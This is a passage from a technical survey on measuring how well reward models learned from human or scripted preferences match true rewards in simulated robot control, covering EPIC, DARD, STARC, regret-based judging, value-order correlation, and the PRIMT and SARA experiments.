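| Learned from preferences | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |

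The distances in the table come from steps with random actions. DARD ranked the two models correctly and EPIC did not. But DARD's distances correspond to correlations of 0.995 and 0.992, a tiny difference compared with the difference in returns. On an expert's steps, the correlations were 0.93 and 0.87, so DARD again ranked the models correctly but gave little indication of how much better one was.

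DARD has a weakness that matters for robot control. When time steps are short and the reward changes smoothly, such as a reward for closeness to the target, all the steps available from a state have nearly the same reward. After DARD subtracts the neighbours' averages, little remains except the network's noise. Wulfe and colleagues therefore advise using DARD only where at least some neighbouring steps have clearly different rewards.

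### STARC: equal when all policies rank equally

Like shaping, averaging a reward over random outcomes doesn't change how policies rank. Suppose that pushing a door opens it half the time. One reward function gives 1 if the door opens and 0 if it doesn't, and another gives 0.5 either way. Every policy has the same expected return under both, but the rewards differ on individual steps, so the EPIC distance between them can be positive.

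Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a family of distances that also removes this difference. Their simplest correction uses the value $V^\pi$ of any fixed policy $\pi$, for instance one that acts at random:

$$c(R)(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[R(s,a,S') - V^\pi(s) + \gamma V^\pi(S')\big].$$

Shaping the reward with a potential $\Phi$ lowers the value of every state by $\Phi(s)$, which cancels the change in the reward. Averaging over the next state $S'$ removes the difference in the door-pushing example. The next step is to divide each corrected reward by its overall size and measure the distance between the two. In theory this distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

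The distance also gives upper and lower bounds on how much true return can be lost by relying on the learned reward. When the learned reward ranks two policies in the wrong order, the loss is the difference between their true returns, divided by the difference in true return between the best and worst policies. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues prove that the largest such loss lies between two constant multiples of the distance. EPIC has no such lower bound, and its upper bound uses the size of the true reward instead of the range of achievable returns.

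One experiment compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments with 32 states. The loss had a correlation of 0.778 with EPIC, 0.782 with DARD and 0.856 with the corresponding STARC distance. The distance can be calculated exactly in environments this small, but in Reacher, which has continuous states, it had to be estimated from samples. The estimate was 0.90 for a shaped copy of the true reward, which should have a distance of 0, compared with 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negative of the true reward. The estimates put the three rewards in the right order, but the 0.90 can't be interpreted on its own.

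| Measure | Differences it ignores | Steps on which it uses the rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Plain correlation | Scale and offset | Recorded steps |
| EPIC | Scale, offset, shaping | Recorded steps and random pairs of states, some impossible |
| DARD | Scale, offset, shaping | Recorded steps and nearby steps from a transition model |
| STARC | Scale, offset, shaping, division among possible next states | All possible steps in theory; sampled steps, and those of a fixed policy, in practice |

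STARC also suits the kind of reward model described earlier, which takes a state and an action as input but not the next state. In a deterministic simulator, such a network can still learn shaping, because the state and action determine the next state. STARC's correction with $V^\pi$ removes this shaping, but EPIC cannot fully remove it, because pairing the state with a random next state doesn't change the network's output.

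EPIC and DARD compute a pooled correlation, which has the weakness described earlier. Correcting both rewards for shaping and then correlating them within trajectories avoids this weakness. If the uncorrected correlation is low and the corrected one is high, shaping explains most of the disagreement. If both are low, shaping does not explain it.

### Judges who compare decisions

With the scripted judge, the reward is the right target, up to these harmless changes, because the script really does add up rewards. People may not. Knox and co-workers proposed in 2022 that people instead judge how far a segment departs from the best possible behaviour. Let $V^*(s)$ be the return that an optimal policy expects from state $s$, and $Q^*(s,a)$ the return it expects after first taking action $a$. The difference $A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$ is the *optimal advantage*. It is 0 for a best action and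 negative for any other. A segment's *regret* is the sum of these shortfalls:

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big] = -\sum_t A^*(s_t,a_t).$$

The probability of preferring one segment is again a logistic function, now of the difference in regret. Suppose an agent is trying to reach a goal and every step has a reward of −1. A segment of two steps towards the goal and a segment of two steps away from it both have a return of −2, so a judge who adds up rewards has no preference between them. The first segment has a regret of 0 and the second has a regret of 4, because the agent has wasted two steps and needs two more to get back.

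In a deterministic environment, the intermediate values cancel as they do with shaping, and the regret of a segment of $L$ steps becomes $V^*(s_0) - \sum_t r_t - V^*(s_L)$. The judge therefore gives credit for the rewards in the segment and for the increase in $V^*$ from its first state to its last. For complete attempts from the same start, this produces the same preferences as summing rewards. Only other comparisons, such as those between shorter segments, can distinguish the two theories.

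To see which theory fits people better, Knox and colleagues collected 1,812 preferences from 50 online workers. The workers drove a delivery van across a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, hitting a sheep cost 50, and each move cost 1 or 2 dollars, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. The workers learned these amounts and practised driving before they compared segments. Their choices depended on both the money earned in a segment and the change in the van's prospects, roughly as regret predicts. The regret model predicted the choices better than summed rewards did, and rewards learned with it led to better policies.

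Knox and colleagues gathered a second batch of comparisons specifically to help the summed-reward model, which had produced policies worse than random movement without them, so the choice of segments was not biased against it. But the result comes from one simple grid whose rewards people had just learned, and the study excluded workers who showed poor understanding. The regret model also assumes that a judge can recognise good decisions, which is less plausible for the joint movements of a simulated robot.

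Regret-based preferences also determine more about the optimal policy. Knox and colleagues prove that, given unlimited comparisons of all segments of some fixed length, any reward that reproduces the preferences has the same optimal policies as the true one. A segment has zero regret exactly when every action in it is optimal, so the top-ranked segments identify all the optimal actions. This works even when the judge makes no errors. In the earlier gamble, an error-free judge of outcomes could not distinguish a prize of 9 from one of 11. A judge of regret prefers the safe action when the prize is 9 and the gamble when it is 11, regardless of how the gamble turns out. However, the theorem does not establish whether the individual step rewards match the true ones.

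### When the model has learned an advantage

Most training code models preferences as coming from summed rewards. If the judge responds to regret instead, the same loss fits a function whose sums match those of the optimal advantage, $A^*$. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2024) therefore argues that the network learns an approximation of $A^*$. Its output should then be compared with $A^*$, which in a simulator requires a good estimate of the optimal value function, $V^*$, for example from an agent trained on the true reward.

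The choice of target changes what a good curve looks like. Suppose a robot arm needs four steps to open a door (approach, grip, pull, open) and each step has a reward of −1. In one attempt, the arm lets go of the handle after gripping it and has to grip again, so it takes six steps. The reward is −1 at every step. The advantage is −2 when the arm lets go, because of the wasted step and the extra grip, and 0 at the other five steps. In a flawless attempt, the advantage is 0 throughout. A model that predicted advantage perfectly would therefore be flat along expert trajectories, where correlation is undefined, and correlation could measure its quality only on attempts with mistakes.

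Using the exact advantage as a reward doesn't change the optimal policy. Since $A^*(s,a)$ equals the expected reward plus $\gamma V^*(S') - V^*(s)$, it is the true reward with shaping, averaged over the next state. Its STARC distance from the true reward would be zero. It is also easy to learn from, because every state has an optimal value of 0 under this reward and an agent can take the action with the highest immediate reward, whatever the discount.

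The errors in a learned advantage can matter more when an agent adds them up. Suppose the network's output in the door task is 1.1 too high at every step, an error that comparisons of equal-length segments cannot reveal. Once the arm has gripped the handle, pulling scores 1.1 and holding still scores 0.1, so an agent that takes the highest-scoring action pulls the handle. If the agent instead treats the scores as rewards, it gets 2.2 in total for pulling the handle and opening the door, which ends the attempt, but 0.1 for every step it holds still. With no discount or time limit, it never opens the door because it can always collect more by holding still.

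The 2024 paper traces such failures to states where the highest learned advantage is not 0, and to loops that return the agent to the same state with a positive total. Subtracting the highest learned advantage in each state removed the problem. In 90 small grid worlds, agents that used the corrected function as a reward behaved exactly like agents that took the highest-scoring action. Without this correction, Knox and colleagues report, the error can bias an agent towards ending an attempt or towards never ending it. In tasks of variable length, treating the advantage as a reward works only with an uncommon change to data gathering, and even then somewhat less well than using the advantage directly. This may explain why methods that assume summed rewards often succeed with human judges, since in many benchmarks every attempt has the same length.

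### Judges who value where a segment ends

In Marklund and Van Roy's account, described above, a person scores a segment by $\sum_t r_t + V(s_L)$, where $V$ reflects the person's own beliefs. The regret account also subtracts the value of the starting state and assumes that the person knows the optimal behaviour. In a deterministic environment, the two accounts predict the same choices if both segments start in the same state and the person's beliefs match $V^*$.

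If the starting states differ, the disagreement affects what a network can learn. Suppose one segment begins with the gripper on the handle and stays there, while another begins far away and ends on the handle. Both earn no reward and end equally well, so someone who values only the end state is indifferent, but someone who judges by regret prefers the second. A network that adds up step scores can represent the improvement from start to end by scoring each step by its change in value. It generally cannot represent the end value alone, because the same steps would need different scores in different segments. If people judge by end value, the network's errors would therefore come from the form of the model, and neither the reward nor the advantage would be a fully fair target. Marklund and Van Roy's method avoids this by learning $V$ separately, so that the remaining step scores can be compared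 with the reward, allowing for shaping.

### Reward, progress and change in progress

Because robot videos seldom come with rewards, many models predict progress, or how much of the task is complete. The attempt in which the arm lets go of the handle shows how progress differs from reward. In the table, progress is the share of the four necessary steps that the arm no longer has to do.

| What the arm does | Reward for opening | Cost of time | Advantage, given the cost of time | Progress | Change in progress |
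|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approaches | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Grips | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Lets go | 0 | −1 | −2 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Grips again | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Pulls | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Opens the door | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |

The reward for opening correlates at 0.77 with progress but only 0.20 with the change in progress. Every column correctly describes the same attempt, so neither figure shows an error. With a reward of −1 per step, the value of a state is minus the number of steps left, so progress is this value rescaled. The change in progress and the advantage differ only in scale and offset, so their correlation is exactly 1.

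An agent cannot use these quantities interchangeably. If the reward is progress, an arm that pauses before the last step of the task earns 0.75 at every time step, so pausing for 100 time steps earns far more than opening the door. If the reward is the change in progress, the total is 1 in every successful attempt, however often the arm lets go and grips again. Some benchmarks, usually those with attempts of fixed length, do give a higher reward at each time step the closer the arm is to success. For a model trained against such a benchmark, a curve that resembles progress is correct.

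### Value-order correlation

Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, proposed Generative Value Learning (GVL), in which a general vision-language model estimates progress from video. On an expert's video of $T$ frames, they define the correct value of frame $t$ as $t/T$. GVL shuffles the frames, reveals only which one came first, and prompts the model for each frame's completion percentage, one after another. The frames are shuffled because, when shown them in order, the model tended to give steadily rising percentages for any video, good or bad.

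Ma and colleagues evaluated GVL with the *value-order correlation* (VOC), which they defined as the rank correlation between the predicted values and the true order of the frames. VOC requires no reward labels, so they could test GVL on 50 public robot datasets and on 250 harder tasks for a two-armed robot. The average VOC was 0.74 on RT-1, a large set of demonstrations. It fell to −0.08 when the model saw each frame alone. On the two-armed tasks, the median was 0.12, and adding one worked example to the prompt raised it to 0.37.

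A high VOC is desirable only if the task advances from frame to frame. In the attempt with the lost grip, the correct progress values have a VOC of 0.85, while a clock scores 1. Ma and colleagues exclude periodic tasks such as wiping and stirring, and expect failed attempts to score low. They use this to detect failures. On six simulated tasks, labelling an attempt a success if its VOC was above 0.5, and a failure otherwise, was correct 71% of the time. Without shuffling the frames, successes and failures had nearly the same distribution of scores.

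This double use makes a low VOC hard to interpret, because either a poor model or a poor video can cause it. DROID, a large dataset of household manipulation, had an average VOC of −0.01, which Ma and colleagues attribute partly to camera views that did not show the robot's movements properly. That explanation is reasonable, but the VOC alone cannot rule out a failure of GVL.

Shuffling the frames prevents the model from reading elapsed time from their order. A later model that receives frames in order or trains on elapsed time, as ReWind does, can score well on VOC by tracking time alone. *Robometer* (2026) uses a version of VOC but also tests whether final rewards rank failed, suboptimal and successful attempts correctly. Robot tests by Tian and colleagues (2026) show why this added test matters, because the predictions of both ReWind and GVL kept rising while the robot spilled nuts. Shuffling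 had therefore not made GVL reliable on mistakes.

Some evidence suggests that VOC predicts usefulness for training. Ma and colleagues trained real two-armed robots to imitate demonstrations, giving more weight to steps with a larger predicted increase in progress. The weighting raised the success rate on four of seven tasks, whose average VOCs ranged from 0.43 to 0.73. It made no difference on a fifth task, with an average VOC of 0.66, and lowered success on the remaining two, with averages of 0.09 and 0.19. Each task had ten trials, so an individual difference such as seven successes against six could easily be chance.

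In a simulator, a stricter test is to start a competent policy from each recorded state, count the steps it needs to finish, and compare predicted progress with the result. For the six-step attempt, a clock that rises by the same amount at every step still has a correlation of 0.87 with true progress, but it cannot predict when the arm lets go. Correlating the step-to-step changes in predicted and true progress therefore tests whether a model detects the mistake, which correlating the progress values can easily miss.

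## Published comparisons of predicted and true rewards in simulated control

Since the early comparisons by Lee and colleagues and by Bewley and colleagues, few studies have measured how well predicted rewards match true rewards step by step. Two recent exceptions are PRIMT, which reports R² values on manipulation tasks, and SARA, which reports Pearson correlations on hopping, walking and kitchen tasks. Both compare several reward models on the same data, but neither isolates step-level credit from the models' other differences.

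### Edited trajectories in PRIMT

PRIMT replaces the human judge with gpt-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts text and images. The model compares two segments, given once as lists of numbers and once as still frames, and answers several times with the segments in random order. Weighted rules merge the answers into one label, or "undecided" if confidence is low.

To improve credit assignment for single steps, Wang and colleagues also have the language model work in three stages to write slightly worse copies of segments that the judge clearly preferred.

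1. It picks out the steps that it considers responsible for the preference.
2. It changes the recorded state or action at one of them, for instance by delaying the gripper or shifting the arm a little. It may smooth two or three steps on either side to keep the motion continuous, but leaves all other steps as they were.
3. It compares the copy with the original. PRIMT keeps the copy only if the model judges it worse.

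PRIMT also discards copies that differ too much from the original and allows at most five per trajectory. In one published example, the robot holds a cube longer before releasing it, and in another it pauses briefly before grasping.

Such pairs give much more information about single steps than ordinary pairs do, because the rewards of the shared steps cancel and the label depends only on the edited steps. In the matrix $D$ from the null-space analysis, an edited pair adds a row that is zero except at the edited steps.

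Wang and colleagues add an auxiliary loss for these pairs. Let $s^*_t$ be a state in the original, $s^{\text{cf}}_t$ the corresponding state in the edited copy, and $H_t$ a mask that is 1 at edited steps and 0 elsewhere. The loss is

$$L_{\text{aux}} = \sum_t H_t \log\!\big(1 + e^{\hat r(s^{\text{cf}}_t) - \hat r(s^*_t)}\big) + \sum_t (1 - H_t)\big(\hat r(s^*_t) - \hat r(s^{\text{cf}}_t)\big)^2.$$

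The first sum pushes the original's reward above the copy's at every edited step, and the second keeps the two rewards equal at the other steps. Training adds this loss to the usual cross-entropy loss, weighted so that the two losses are similar in size.

If an edit changes only one step, all the other rewards cancel in the preference probability, and the cross-entropy loss is already $\log(1 + e^{\hat r(s^{\text{cf}}_t) - \hat r(s^*_t)})$. The first sum repeats this term, so the auxiliary loss just gives the pair more weight. The two losses differ when an edit changes several steps. Suppose it changes two, and the predicted reward is 3 higher for the original at one step and 1 lower at the other. The cross-entropy loss depends only on the total difference of 2 and is about 0.13. The first sum is 1.36, mostly because of the step with the wrong sign. If the predicted reward were instead 1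 higher for the original at both steps, the cross-entropy loss would be the same but the first sum would fall to 0.63. The auxiliary loss therefore favours spreading the difference evenly over the edited steps, which is an assumption about the reward that the label does not establish.

The second sum is zero at every step the edit left unchanged, whatever the network has learned, because a network gives identical inputs identical rewards. The sum can matter only at steps where the copy differs slightly but the mask still counts the step as unedited, as it might for the smoothed neighbours. If a delay moves all the later states back by a few time steps, however, the second sum compares states from different moments and reduces the differences between their predicted rewards.

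The edits also raise the question of what the reward model should predict. Suppose the language model edits a trajectory so that the gripper opens for one step while the robot carries a cube. In the simulator, the cube would fall and the true reward would drop over the following steps. But the later steps of the edited copy still show the cube in the gripper, so the reward model learns to put the whole penalty on the step where the gripper opened. This penalty is credit in the older sense, because it marks the decision that caused the failure, and it is closer to the advantage than to the benchmark's reward. A model that learned it perfectly could therefore score a lower R² against that reward.

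### PRIMT's R² results

Wang and colleagues trained every method with PEBBLE on 100-step segments, with a query session every 5,000 steps and at most 20,000 labels. That maximum is about fourteen times the number PEBBLE needed to match the true reward on locomotion tasks. Their main baseline for comparing rewards was RL-VLM-F, in which a vision-language model labels pairs from images of the robot. They gave it the same keyframes and an equivalent prompt. The tasks below are door opening in Meta-world, and cube stacking and peg insertion in ManiSkill, another manipulation benchmark.

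| Task | R², PRIMT | R², RL-VLM-F |
|---|---|---|
| Door Open | 0.64 | −4.72 |
| StackCube | 0.78 | −1.50 |
| PegInsertionSide | 0.56 | 0.37 |

The study also compared two reduced versions of PRIMT, one without the edited trajectories and one that kept them but dropped the auxiliary loss. RL-VLM-F and both reduced versions produced the noisy or highly variable reward curves mentioned earlier. Wang and colleagues conclude that these models struggle to reward single steps accurately "even if they capture trajectory-level preferences".

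The formula that splits raw R² into three terms implies that a positive R² requires a positive correlation at least as large as the square root of R². If Wang and colleagues computed each value over one set of steps, PRIMT's correlations were at least 0.80, 0.88 and 0.75. RL-VLM-F's was at least 0.61 on the peg task, so its reward model did learn a good part of the reward there. These correlations are respectable, but the true reward in such tasks tends to rise as the arm makes progress, so elapsed time might predict it equally well in a successful attempt.

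The negative values are harder to interpret because they set no lower limit on the correlation. Predictions with the right shape but an average 2.4 standard deviations too high would also score −4.72. The published plots show "normalized" rewards, which might mean min-max scaling, since standardised rewards could not score below −3. If so, a perfect correlation would give an R² of 1, and RL-VLM-F must have made some mistakes about the shape of the reward. The size of those mistakes depends on how much the true reward varied. On the scale from 0 to 1, a typical error would be 0.72 if the true reward had a standard deviation of 0.3, but 0.24 if the standard deviation was 0.1.

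Wang and colleagues do not state how they calculated R² or how many trajectories they used. Readers therefore cannot tell how uncertain the values are, or how much they reflect differences between trajectories rather than within them. If the study used only a few trajectories, a single unusual one could produce a value like −4.72.

### Images, labels and edits

Even with a better measure, comparing PRIMT with RL-VLM-F could not show that edited trajectories improve credit, because the two methods differ in too many other ways. Wang and colleagues kept RL-VLM-F's original reward network, which takes an image as input, while the other methods use PEBBLE's standard network, which receives the simulator's state directly. An image-based network has to learn to locate the door handle before it can reward the gripper for approaching it, and a single image does not show how fast anything is moving.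 RL-VLM-F might therefore have predicted the door reward badly even with perfect labels and perfect credit.

Wang and colleagues also compared the labels of several methods with those of a scripted judge, and found that RL-VLM-F's were less accurate and more often undecided than PRIMT's. Before PRIMT's training, a language model wrote programs that moved the robot in plausible ways, and 200 of the resulting trajectories went into the initial data. These could improve the reward model by showing it successful behaviour early, without changing how it learns from a comparison.

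The study's accuracy figures measure how often gpt-4o's labels agreed with the scripted judge. They don't measure how often a trained reward model ranked two trajectories correctly, so the remark that the weaker models may capture preferences between trajectories is a conjecture. RL-VLM-F may well have failed on both whole trajectories and single steps, in which case its R² is not an example of good ranking with poor credit assignment.

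The two reduced versions of PRIMT make a fairer comparison because they have the same source of labels and the same kind of network. Their policies also did worse. On the door task and a household-object pickup task, with five random seeds each, dropping either the edited trajectories or the auxiliary loss significantly lowered the final success rate. Removing the initial trajectories mostly slowed learning and had little effect on final performance. The auxiliary loss adds little when an edit changes a single step, so the drop without it suggests that the edits usually altered several steps, or that the pairs would have had too little influence relative to ordinary comparisons without the extra weight.

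Wang and colleagues also trained PEBBLE with the scripted judge, whose labels always agree with the true returns. PRIMT performed nearly as well as this version overall and better on the peg task and on sweeping a block into a hole, so correct labels alone were not enough to produce the best policy on those two tasks. Better credit assignment could explain this, as could the initial trajectories. The model trained on correct labels could best separate the two explanations, but the published reward curves omit it. Because its labels are correct and its network receives the true state, any errors in its step rewards would have to come from the limits of comparisons or of training.

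A larger gap in R² also did not mean a larger gap in policy performance. RL-VLM-F's R² was much further below PRIMT's on the Meta-world door task than on either ManiSkill task, but PRIMT's advantage in final performance was 95% on the Meta-world tasks and 117% on the ManiSkill tasks. Each percentage covers several tasks, so this is only a rough check, but it is a reason not to read an R² of −4.72 as three times as bad as one of −1.50.

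### SARA's reward from similarity

*Similarity as Reward Alignment* (Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz, 2025) gives more detailed figures for a different approach, SARA, which is designed to tolerate wrong labels. SARA doesn't use the Bradley-Terry formula, because that formula makes a reward model respond most strongly to the labels it gives the lowest probability. If a model gives one segment a 95% chance of winning, a label that contradicts the prediction produces a gradient on the rewards 19 times as large as one that matches it, so one flipped label can outweigh many correct ones.

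SARA separates all the labelled pairs into a set of preferred segments and a set of rejected ones, without keeping the pairings. One neural network turns each segment into a list of numbers, and another summarises a set of segments as a single list. SARA splits each set randomly into two halves and trains the networks to give similar summaries to halves of the same set and different summaries to halves of different sets. A mislabelled segment has limited influence because it shares few features with the rest of its set.

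After training, SARA summarises the entire preferred set as a fixed vector $z^*$. The predicted reward at step $t$ is the cosine similarity between that vector and the encoding $z_t$ of the trajectory up to that step:

$$\hat r_t = \cos(z_t, z^*).$$

SARA's reward lies between −1 and 1 and depends on everything the agent has done so far, so the same state and action can receive different rewards in different trajectories. If a robot walks well for 50 steps and then stumbles, the encoding still includes the 50 good steps, so the reward may fall only slowly. This makes SARA's output closer to a running assessment of the attempt than to the reward of a single step.

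Rajaram and colleagues tested SARA on D4RL, a set of recorded trajectories for offline reinforcement learning, where an agent trains on fixed data without acting in the simulator. They used data from a one-legged robot (Hopper), a two-legged robot (Walker) and a robot arm performing household tasks (kitchen). For Hopper and Walker, the "medium-replay" data record an agent's attempts as it trained to moderate skill, and the "medium-expert" data mix moderate and expert attempts. People had labelled 100 to 500 pairs per dataset, and the researchers flipped 0%, 10%, 20% or 40% of the labels that expressed a preference.

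The main baseline was Preference Transformer, a reward model that also uses earlier steps but trains on pairs with a Bradley-Terry loss. The table gives the Pearson correlation between predicted and benchmark rewards, averaged over eight seeds.

| Dataset | Preference Transformer: 0% flipped | 20% | 40% | SARA: 0% flipped | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-replay | 0.04 | 0.03 | −0.04 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.02 |
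| Hopper, medium-expert | −0.09 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Walker, medium-replay | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| Walker, medium-expert | 0.50 | 0.11 | −0.14 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.51 |
| Kitchen, partial | 0.22 | −0.10 | −0.15 | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Kitchen, mixed | 0.01 | −0.26 | −0.24 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

SARA had the higher average correlation on every dataset at every error rate, including the 10% rate that the table omits, but its results varied much more between seeds. On Hopper medium-expert with 20% of labels flipped, the standard deviation was 0.55 around an average of 0.14, so some of the eight models must have correlated well with the benchmark and others negatively. On the kitchen data, the standard deviation was between 0.28 and 0.38.

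These correlations pool all the steps of a dataset, so they don't show how much of SARA's advantage comes from better credit within trajectories. Suppose half of the true reward's variance lies between trajectories, as does 90% of the variance in SARA's predicted reward. If the trajectories' average predicted and true rewards correlated perfectly, but the two rewards were uncorrelated within trajectories, the pooled correlation would still be $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.9} = 0.67$. A reward that assesses the whole attempt so far could easily behave this way, especially on data that mix moderate and expert attempts. The pooled figures for Preference Transformer are also ambiguous, because a value near zero could combine a correlation of 0.5 within trajectories with one of −0.5 between them.

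### Correlations and returns

Rajaram and colleagues then trained policies on the predicted rewards with Implicit Q-Learning (IQL), an offline algorithm that avoids relying on actions missing from the data. They scored the policies by their true return, on a scale where an expert gets about 100. SARA beat Preference Transformer in 16 of 24 combinations of dataset and error rate and lost the other 8. It should have won all 24 if step-level agreement determined policy quality.

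| Dataset and share of flipped labels | Correlation, Preference Transformer | Correlation, SARA | Return, Preference Transformer | Return, SARA | Return, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper medium-expert, 0% | −0.09 | 0.55 | 89.6 | 80.5 | 80.8 |
| Walker medium-expert, 20% | 0.11 | 0.81 | 109.4 | 108.4 | 107.6 |
| Walker medium-expert, 40% | −0.14 | 0.51 | 93.7 | 109.0 | 107.6 |
| Kitchen mixed, 10% | −0.26 | −0.14 | 53.4 | 50.3 | 54.0 |
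| Hopper medium-replay, 20% | 0.03 | 0.36 | 49.8 | 82.9 | 92.3 |

Rajaram and colleagues highlight Hopper medium-expert, where Preference Transformer produced better policies than SARA even though its rewards had almost no correlation with the benchmark's. They suggest that on data with many expert attempts, training on a reward learned from good labels can produce a better policy than training on the benchmark's own reward. The results are too uncertain to establish this. The returns had standard deviations of 28 for Preference Transformer and 48 for SARA, so with eight seeds each, the standard error of the 9-point difference is about 20. Returns from policies trained on the true reward varied nearly as much as SARA's.

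The Walker data are stronger evidence that a low correlation can be harmless. With 20% of labels flipped, reward models with correlations of 0.11 and 0.81 led to practically the same return, and neither method's results varied much between seeds. With 40% flipped, Preference Transformer's correlation was consistently negative (with a standard deviation of 0.03), yet its policies earned 93.7 on average. Rajaram and colleagues also tested a version of Preference Transformer that skips the highest-loss comparisons in each training step, up to 30% of the total. On the mixed kitchen data with 40% flipped, its correlation was −0.49, but its policies earned 46.4, compared with 54.0 for the true reward.

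The kitchen policies probably learned little from predicted rewards that had a correlation of −0.49 with the true rewards. Their performance more likely came mostly from the recorded attempts, since an offline algorithm that stays close to good data can perform well with a poor reward. Training the same algorithm on a constant reward would show how much of each return comes from the data alone. Without that control, the SARA results are weak evidence that wrong step rewards are harmless in general. Little can be inferred from them about PEBBLE's setting, where the agent seeks out new behaviour and can find states to which the model assigns too much reward.

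The reward does matter on some datasets, such as Hopper medium-replay. Preference Transformer's return there went from 74.5 with the original labels to 86.3, 49.8 and 58.7 as the share of flipped labels rose. The correlation between its predicted rewards and the true rewards stayed between −0.04 and 0.08 throughout, so the predicted rewards changed in some way that affected the policy but that the correlation did not capture.

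In a Wilcoxon test over all 24 combinations of dataset and error rate, SARA's returns were higher than Preference Transformer's ($p = 0.0065$). This probably overstates the evidence, because the test treats the four error rates on each of the six datasets as separate observations. SARA's steadiness is clearer, since going from 0% to 20% flipped labels never lowered its average return by as much as 3 points on any dataset and sometimes raised it.

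### Human labels and the benchmark's reward

In SARA's experiments, an error rate of 0% means that the researchers flipped no labels. The labels could still disagree with the benchmark's reward function, because they came from people who never saw it. Rajaram and colleagues defend the comparison by saying that the labellers' instructions closely matched the benchmark, which for Hopper rewards speed and stability. But they also note that human labels and true rewards often disagree, and that people may have preferred many segments that were poor by the benchmark's standard.

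A low correlation may therefore be partly due to the labels. For example, a labeller might dislike a fast but ungainly hop that the benchmark rewards highly. A reward model that learned this preference perfectly would correlate less well with the benchmark than one that didn't learn it. When the labels come from the scripted judge, a mismatch in the rewards is always due to flaws in the training data or the model, apart from harmless changes such as shaping. Human labels add another possible cause, which is that the model accurately learned preferences that differ from the benchmark.

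Some of SARA's advantage seems to come from disregarding people's choices. Rajaram and colleagues plotted the encodings of the labelled Hopper segments and found that some preferred segments with low true reward lay far from $z^*$, so SARA in effect went against the labels on these segments. This raises agreement with the benchmark and is desirable if the labellers made mistakes, but if they cared about something other than the true reward, SARA would have discarded a legitimate preference expressed in a minority of the labels.

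Results from the version of Preference Transformer that skips implausible comparisons support the same conclusion. On the original, unflipped labels, skipping them raised the correlation from 0.50 to 0.73 on Walker medium-expert and from 0.34 to 0.50 on Walker medium-replay. Many of the skipped labels presumably conflicted with the benchmark. Yet the policies' returns on these two datasets changed by little more than a point. On Hopper medium-expert, the correlation rose from −0.09 to 0.14, but the average return fell from 89.6 to 71.3.

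The maze reward that Gleave and colleagues learned from preferences agreed with the true reward far more closely. The maze task was much simpler, so the difference from SARA's figures cannot be attributed to the judge alone. A direct test would have both people and a script label the same Hopper segments.

### Other recent comparisons

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) trains reward functions on several types of feedback in six simulated locomotion tasks, with three seeds for each task and noise level. It correlates the learned reward functions with the true reward and with one another. Comparing them with one another is useful even when the true reward is unknown. If two reward functions learned from different feedback disagree about many steps, either at least one is wrong about those steps or they differ only by a harmless transformation. Agreement is weaker evidence,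 because both may have learned the same mistake. The study also plots predictions along randomly chosen sequences, which avoids selecting only flattering examples.

In LEMUR, Adikari and colleagues mainly use a Spearman correlation over states from evaluation runs. They also report a Pearson correlation on the raw values and an average of the correlations within trajectories. They call the Pearson measure "Value-Order Correlation", but it is not comparable with the video measure of the same name, which uses frame order instead of a true reward.

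Adikari and colleagues prefer the Spearman correlation because, they argue, preferences determine a reward only up to an order-preserving transformation. This holds for error-free comparisons in some environments, but comparisons of longer segments can rule out such transformations. Suppose segment A has true rewards 0, 0, 3, segment B has 2, 2, 0, and the model predicts the square of every reward. Squaring keeps the individual rewards in order, but B has the higher true total (4 to 3) while A has the higher predicted total (9 to 8), so an error-free comparison of the two segments would rule out the squared rewards.

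| Segment | True rewards | True return | Predicted rewards | Predicted return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0, 3 | 3 | 0, 0, 9 | 9 |
| B | 2, 2, 0 | 4 | 4, 4, 0 | 8 |

The Spearman correlation over the six steps is 1, and the Pearson correlation is 0.97. Within each segment the Pearson correlation is exactly 1. Yet the model ranks A above B, the opposite of what a faultless judge would do. Adikari and colleagues warn that a model can agree closely with the true reward on individual states and still put whole behaviours in the wrong order.

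## Training methods that redistribute credit within a trajectory

Comparisons don't determine how a return is divided among its steps, so a method that improves the division needs other information. PRIMT's auxiliary loss uses edited trajectories, and SARA uses a trajectory's similarity to the preferred set. Other methods use a model of the environment, an expert's demonstration or the reasons a judge gives for a choice. One recent method leaves the step values unchanged and trains the policy on whole segments instead. The main evidence for all of these methods is the performance of the trained policy, which can improve even when step-level credit does not.

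### Importance from a world model

Hindsight PRIOR adds a second loss to PEBBLE. Verma and Metcalf assume that people judge a clip by the few moments that sum it up, and that these moments are the most useful for predicting what comes next. To find them, the method trains a *world model*, a network that predicts the next state from the steps so far. The network is a transformer, which combines its inputs using weights called *attention*. A large weight on an earlier step means the prediction draws heavily on that step.

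1. The world model reads a labelled segment. The attention on each step, averaged over the network's layers, gives an importance $\alpha_t$.
2. The reward model's predictions for the segment add up to a return $\hat G$.
3. Each step gets a target of $\alpha_t \hat G$, its share of that return.
4. A squared-error term pulls the predicted rewards towards these targets:

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \big(\hat r_t - \alpha_t \hat G\big)^2.$$

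Here $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual cross-entropy loss, and $\lambda$ brings the two terms to a similar size. The world model learns from the replay buffer, so the method needs no additional labels.

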